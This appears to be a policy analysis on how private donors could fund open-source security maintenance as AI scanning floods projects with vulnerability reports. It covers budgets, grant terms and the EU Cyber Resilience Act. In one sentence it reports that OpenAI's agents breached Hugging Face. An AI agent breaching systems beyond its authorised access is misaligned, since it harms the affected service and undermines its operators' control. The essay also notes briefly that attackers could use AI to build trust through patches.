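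The surge in vulnerability reports from AI scanning may be temporary. Reported vulnerabilities in OpenSSL also surged after Heartbleed as people cleared out old faults, then returned to their earlier rate. A temporary surge would justify hiring extra reviewers for a year or two. But better models may keep finding flaws that earlier ones missed, and AI is also helping people write new code. In the survey Kearns describes, 58% of respondents said they were releasing code faster than security reviewers could keep up, and 60% said AI tools had increased the number of outside packages they used.

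Maintainers should easily be able to hand some of their work to AI models, which can already spot duplicate reports, reproduce an attack, draft a patch and write a test for it. Aniszczyk and colleagues argue that maintainers need access to these tools and time to learn them and act on the results. They also warn that even experienced users can use up a budget on a single task. Apache's plan to let projects run their own scans while the foundation manages the bill would protect volunteers from that expense.

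Other decisions are harder to automate because they depend on what the project owes its users. PHP's team already had several draft repairs for its memory fault and could not agree on one. An AI model could have written more drafts, but the team would still have had to agree on which to release. Projects also have to be careful about accepting patches from strangers, even when the patches work, because an attacker could use AI to build up a record of useful changes much faster than Jia Tan did.

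The Netty maintainer's argument is more convincing for now. AI companies are donating scans, but few people know a project's code well enough to approve a repair. Paying for their time, and for specialists who check reports before maintainers receive them, will probably do more good than paying for more searching. Scanning is still worth funding for small projects that nobody has scanned, provided that the same grant pays for the repairs. The need to fund review over searching could ease first for memory errors, where a proof checker can do much of the review. One sign of this would be projects releasing fixes faster even as the number of valid reports kept rising.

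## How could a private funder build lasting security capacity for AI software?

If open-source security is short of maintainers' time, a private donor could pay for more of that time. Donors who worry about AI already give far more each year than Alpha-Omega does, but little of their money seems to reach the software that AI systems share.

### Who already funds AI security

The largest of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Its main funder is Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its 2024 commitments to technical AI safety, security and field-building at $168 million. For 2026 it expected to make about $1 billion in AI grants from Good Ventures' money alone, according to a forum post, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on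 grantmakers*. The second figure covers all its AI work, so the two do not show how fast its security funding has grown.

Much of this money goes to research, policy and training. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, invited work on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It also listed rewards for finding security flaws in AI, but not the upkeep of open-source software. Applicants had to show that their work would reduce the risk of a global catastrophe. A maintainer could argue that a flaw in a common library might let someone steal a powerful model, but the funder was looking for other kinds of work.

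Other funders have similar priorities. Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy founded by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, sought research in its 2026 call on why advanced models misbehave and how to measure and control the risks. It offered up to $1 million per project in one tier and $1–5 million or more in another, over one to three years, according to Technion's *Schmidt Sciences*. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* is closer to software security. It covers designs that can be proved secure and AI tools for finding vulnerabilities, but the institute planned to fund only a few projects in its third-quarter round.

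Zaremba writes in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the OpenAI Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". Cybersecurity is one of the programme's four areas, and Zaremba expects to spend heavily on organisations that cannot afford good defences. Open-source projects would fit that description, though Zaremba does not mention them. GitHub lists the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation among the backers of its Secure Open Source Fund, which supports such projects.

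AI companies mostly give their own products. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* announced $1 billion in subsidised access to its security models, training and support for organisations that protect essential services. The company had separately committed $10 million in credits for its models. OpenAI's *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem* names the security firms Socket, Semgrep, Calif and Trail of Bits as the first recipients.

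In March 2026 the Linux Foundation announced $12.5 million for open-source security, a little over 1% of what Coefficient Giving expected to spend on AI that year. Adding up all the programmes would give a misleading total, because funders often give through one another, and the *AI safety funder bulletin* warns that its tables count some money twice.

### Where a private grant would add something

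A grant adds least where someone else would have paid for the work. Suppose a donor offers $300,000 for a year of an engineer's time at a project, and there is a 60% chance that a company would have funded that year anyway. On average the donor adds 0.4 of a year's work, so each extra year costs $750,000. At an obscure library where that chance is 10%, an extra year costs about $333,000. These figures assume that the company would not have spent the money it saved on another project in need.

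Banks and large companies now pay heavily to repair the software they use themselves. IBM and Red Hat have assigned $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). A donor cannot match that and does not need to. But Akrites, the Linux Foundation's joint repair effort, plans to prioritize reports from Lightwell and Athena, so a flaw that matters to neither group's customers could wait. A donor could pay for the projects that get the lowest priority.

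Companies have also funded security engineers for surprisingly short terms. In May 2026 Alpha-Omega began a resident security engineer programme, which now has 26 people in 11 ecosystems, including Rust, PHP and the Linux kernel. Their posts lasted six months, and the fund has renewed the programme for another six, according to Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs*. At OpenSSF's planning rate of $300,000 a year, 26 full-time engineers would cost $7.8 million a year, more than Alpha-Omega's total grants in 2025.

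The engineers are busy. Drupal, a system for running websites, published 256 security advisories between June and October, more than in the previous 30 months combined. The Erlang Ecosystem Foundation, which supports a smaller programming language, went from one CVE in January to 80 in August. Alpha-Omega projects that the 26 engineers will validate, triage or fix about 7,300 findings in six months, or about 11 a week each. It extrapolated that figure from the engineers' own reports in two-week surveys, and the total combines flaws they fixed with reports they only validated or triaged.

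A six-month post may give an engineer enough time to clear a backlog, but it is barely enough to learn a large codebase, and the engineer soon has to look for another job. A private donor could extend the most useful of these posts to five years. That would add few people at first, but the projects would keep the engineers who had learned the code.

### Six ways to spend the money

The ratings in the table are judgements based on the record since 2014.

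| Option | Additionality | Speed | Independence from AI companies | Staying power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Join a consortium | Low where members would pay anyway | Fast, since staff are in place | Low, unless the donor gets a vote | As long as members renew |
| Fund a foundation's security staff | High for posts no company will support | Months to hire | Good, if the foundation has several funders | Good, if the foundation can take over the cost |
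| Pay maintainers directly | High for little-known projects | Fast | Good | Poor once payments stop |
| Commission audits with repair money | Medium | Months | Good | Fixes and tests last, but the auditors leave |
| Run a shared response team | Low for software that Akrites' members use, higher elsewhere | Very fast once staffed | Depends on who sets priorities | Poor in quiet years |
| Seed an endowment | Low at first | Slow | Very good | Permanent |

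A donor could join an existing consortium but would have to negotiate how its money is used. In September 2026 the OpenJS Foundation, which hosts Node.js, began a fund whose partners contribute at least $100,000 a year. Half goes to rewards for people who find vulnerabilities and half to maintainers who fix them. The foundation argues that without rewards researchers would leave flaws undiscovered. That argument was stronger before AI made flaws easy to search for, and the head of Socket, one of the first two partners, said on joining that repairs were now the bottleneck. Partners also receive publicity, which is useful to a security company but of little use to a charity. A donor could ask for its whole contribution, rather than half, to go to maintainers.

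Direct payments to maintainers are simple, but small ones fund very little work. *OSS Grants* (rauchg, 2025) lists 35 grants of $1,000, each of which would pay for about seven hours at OpenSSF's planning rate. Grants this small work better as thanks than as a way to get repairs done. The Django Fellowship is a more useful example for security. It paid developers to work full time on triage and security releases for Django, a widely used web framework, and *Securing Open Source Software at the Source* (Ramaswami, 2021) recommended it as a model for government grants.

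Large donors also struggle to make small payments. Coefficient Giving prefers first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, and it closed its governance call partly because it was short of staff time. A maintainer who needs $75,000 falls below that range, but a foundation applying on behalf of 20 such maintainers would need $1.5 million, which is within it.

A donor could fund an existing response team rather than build one. The audit organiser OSTIF, for example, has six researchers working through about 450 reported issues under Alpha-Omega's programme. An endowment would last longest, but $50 million at a 4% annual payout would support only six or seven engineers.

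Paying for staff at existing foundations looks like the best core for a new programme. The staff would work in organisations that maintainers already know, and they would make the other options more effective. An audit, for example, is more useful when someone is there to act on its findings.

### $10 million a year for five years

The following budget is an illustration. Its unit costs come from OpenSSF's planning rate, OSTIF's audit prices and the PHP repair of 2026.

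| Item | Calculation | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Resident engineers | 14 × $300,000 | $4.2 million |
| Audits with repair money | 6 × $300,000 | $1.8 million |
| Succession at single-maintainer projects | 20 × $75,000 | $1.5 million |
| Emergency reserve | About five repairs the size of PHP's | $1.0 million |
| Evaluation | 5% of the total | $0.5 million |
| Administration | 10% of the total | $1.0 million |
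| Total | | $10.0 million |

The salary figure matters most, and OpenSSF thought it could be off by 50% either way. The first line pays for nine engineers at $450,000 each, or 28 at $150,000. Alpha-Omega's 2024 grants to ten organisations for security staff averaged $286,000 per organisation, so $300,000 is probably about right for foundations that hire in the United States, though generous for many other countries.

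Four of the engineers could work at package registries, five on numerical libraries and the programs that read model files, and three on build and release tools. The other two would go wherever a project was in trouble. None would work for a company like LiteLLM, which has customers to pay for its security.

The budget allows $300,000 for each audit and the repairs that follow, rounded up from $292,000. The audit accounts for $117,000, based on OSTIF's 2025 average, and repairs account for $175,000, based on the estimated cost of three PHP developers for 71 days. Many projects will need less for repairs, and the money left over should go to the emergency reserve. Six audits a year would be a 25% increase on the 24 that OSTIF published in 2025.

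The succession money pays for a quarter of an engineer's time at each project, so a foundation could employ one person to help four related projects. The existing maintainer could take up to a third of the money for time spent teaching. Support would last two and a half years per project, because building trust takes time, so the programme would reach 40 projects in all. That is a modest start, since about 311 of the 730 PyPI packages in the 2026 model have one maintainer. Choosing the first 20 projects by lot would give the evaluators a comparison group at no extra cost.

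Unspent emergency money should carry over each year so that the donor's staff don't feel pressure to find emergencies before the year ends. The money can pay maintainers to take leave from other jobs, which is often quicker than hiring someone new to the project. Two people at the fund should be able to approve a payment within a day or two.

Administration at 10% is close to what Alpha-Omega spends and below OSTIF's 13%. Donors sometimes set limits on these costs that are too low. Schmidt Sciences, for instance, limits indirect costs to 10% of a project, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Researchers at a large university may manage with that limit, but a small software foundation still has to pay for contracts, payroll and legal advice. The planning rate already covers those costs for each engineer, so the donor should not cut them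 again.

Salaries will also rise. If they increase by 3% a year, 14 engineers will cost about $1.3 million more over five years than the table allows. Hiring eight in the first year and six in the second would save $1.8 million, which covers the increase. Staggered hiring is also more realistic, since few people have the skills and most of them already have jobs.

### What the grant agreement should require

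The failures described earlier suggest five terms, most of which cost little.

1. The donor gives two years' notice before it stops paying for a post. To keep that promise for 14 engineers, it needs $8.4 million set aside at all times. In a five-year programme, it would have to decide about renewal by the end of the third year.
2. The project names one person who can choose between competing fixes if the developers cannot agree within, say, 30 days. Such a person might have ended PHP's two-year delay. The donor should have no say in who this person is or what they decide.
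3. At least two people can publish a release, and the second one does so at least once a year to prove it. Their credentials should be on separate devices, so that an attacker cannot easily take over both accounts, as one did at LiteLLM.
4. The project publishes how many flaws it has confirmed, fixed and released, along with the number of serious flaws still open and the age of the oldest. It can do this without describing any of them. Such a count in April 2025 would have told PHP's funders that work remained.
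5. Donors get no early access to vulnerabilities, fixes or repaired versions. Any distributor that receives a fix in advance does so under the project's own rules.

The fourth term would let donors check promises that funders have already made. Alpha-Omega said it would judge its use of the March 2026 money by whether maintainers reduce risk and fix serious flaws faster, not by how much AI they adopt. Checking this will require regular figures on repair times.

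The fifth could become easier to keep. In October 2026 Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency paid for research on which vulnerabilities need to be kept secret. OpenJS Foundation's *Sovereign Tech Agency Invests in OpenJS* describes a plan to sort Node.js vulnerabilities by risk and test whether developers can fix some of them in public. If they can safely fix a flaw that way, there is no early access for anyone to sell or leak. The experiment needs care, because AI has made it easier for attackers to turn a public patch into an attack.

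The terms should apply in full only to projects with paid staff. A lone volunteer cannot name a second person on the day the grant starts, because the succession money is meant for finding one. The volunteer should have until the end of the two-and-a-half-year grant to do so.

### How the programme could do harm

A foundation that relies on one donor for its security staff has the same problem OpenSSL had, even if it pays better salaries. One remedy is for the donor to announce at the start that its funding will gradually fall. The donor could pay the full cost of each post for three years, 75% in the fourth and 50% in the fifth, while the foundation finds the rest. For 14 posts at the planning rate, this would free $3.15 million, enough for more than ten engineer-years. The donor should keep that money for foundations that try and fail to find other funders, since Alpha-Omega learned that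 self-funding takes years.

The programme could also replace money that companies already give. If a $300,000 grant leads a sponsor to withdraw $100,000, the project gains only $200,000. To discourage this, each foundation could publish its sponsors' contributions every year, so that a company's customers and competitors can see when it withdraws. This would be better than the donor threatening to cut its own grant, which would punish the maintainers for a company's decision.

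Applying for funding can take up time that volunteers would otherwise spend on their projects. Coefficient Giving suggests spending no more than an hour on an initial application and expects the full proposal to take two to six hours. That is little for a charity, but it could be all the time a volunteer has for a project that week, so a host foundation should write the applications and grant reports. Resident engineers can also reduce the number of bad security reports with little effort. Jacob Finkelman, who holds such a post at the Rust Foundation, recommends that each project write a sentence on what it is and isn't for, which helps both AI scanners and maintainers judge whether a report matters.

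AI companies' influence is harder to manage because the donor's own money may come from AI. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' share prices. Stan's example is Redwood Research, a non-profit that has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving and that OpenAI brought in to help investigate how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face.

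Donors who own shares in AI companies have a milder conflict of interest when they fund work on a software library than when they fund an investigation of an AI company, because a memory error is equally dangerous whoever pays to fix it. But they might still favour the libraries their companies use, or be slow to publish an audit that embarrasses one of those companies. Maintainers and independent security specialists should therefore choose the projects, and nobody who works for an AI company or holds a large stake in one should have a vote.

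A fall in AI share prices could also leave Alpha-Omega's sponsors, the OpenAI Foundation and newly rich employees all with less to give in the same year. A donor can protect its own programme by moving the full $50 million into cash and bonds before hiring anyone.

A grant agreement should name a second independent manager from the start, in case the first one closes. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropies paid for the AI Safety Fund, and the Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran it. In June 2025 the institute announced that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, which those four companies had founded, then took over the fund's management, according to the forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. This ended an arrangement meant to put some distance between the companies and the grants, though it does not show that the forum chose projects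 badly.

### Should users pay instead?

Some people would object to the whole programme because companies earn large profits from open-source software, so a charity that pays for its security is subsidising them. Quintin wants corporations to contribute, while Ramaswami prefers government funding and points out that nobody would rely solely on companies and philanthropies to maintain public roads and bridges. Money spent on a library also can't fund AI safety research that no company has a commercial reason to support.

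Contracts are one way to make users pay, and the banks in the Open Source Enterprise Resiliency Alliance already use them. A contract creates a duty to fix flaws and usually lasts as long as the customer needs the software. But it first benefits the customer's own versions, and users will not sign one for a library they do not know they use.

Law can require security work from companies that would never volunteer to do it. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network. Manufacturers must check that the components they build in, including free open-source ones, do not make the product insecure. They must generally handle vulnerabilities for at least five years. If they find a flaw in a component, they must report it to the component's maintainer and share any fix they write.

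Since 11 September 2026, the Act as adopted has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, with a first warning due within 24 hours. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Serious breaches of the Act can bring fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The Act largely spares people who publish open-source code without selling it. It creates a category with lighter duties, the "open-source software steward", for organisations such as foundations that give lasting support to software meant for commercial use. A steward must have a cybersecurity policy and cooperate with regulators, but does not face the Act's fines. This puts most of the responsibility on the companies that earn money from the software.

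But the Act does not require manufacturers to pay maintainers. A company can meet its duties by writing a fix and sending it to the project, where someone still has to review it. If 50 manufacturers find the same flaw, the maintainer could receive 50 reports and several incompatible patches. OpenSSF has set up a policy group to give open-source developers a voice in such rules.

Nor does a fine remove the free-rider problem. In the earlier example based on Varian's model, users acting alone left a 10% chance of failure. Suppose the threat of fines doubles what each user has at stake, from ten units of effort to 20:

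20 × *e*^(−*X*) = 1, so *X* = ln 20 ≈ 3.0

The chance of failure falls to 5%. That is a real improvement, but the best outcome for the group is a chance of one in 10,000, so users also need a way to pool their money.

The law also leaves gaps. An AI service that people use only through a browser generally falls outside the Act. No manufacturer has a clear duty to support a package registry, because a registry is not a component of anyone's product. An abandoned library may have no maintainer to receive a manufacturer's fix.

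The objection is therefore strongest for software that companies own or sell, which a donor should not fund, and weaker for registries, small shared libraries and abandoned code. Waiting for the law would also leave AI software exposed until at least the end of 2027, and probably longer, because regulators will need time to enforce it.

To avoid weakening the law in the meantime, a donor should not fund the paperwork that manufacturers need to comply. Foundations should charge companies for that work. If the programme began in January 2027, the renewal decision would come at the end of 2029, two years after the main duties take effect. By then the donor could see which projects manufacturers were paying for, stop supporting those, and move the engineers to projects that still had no other support.
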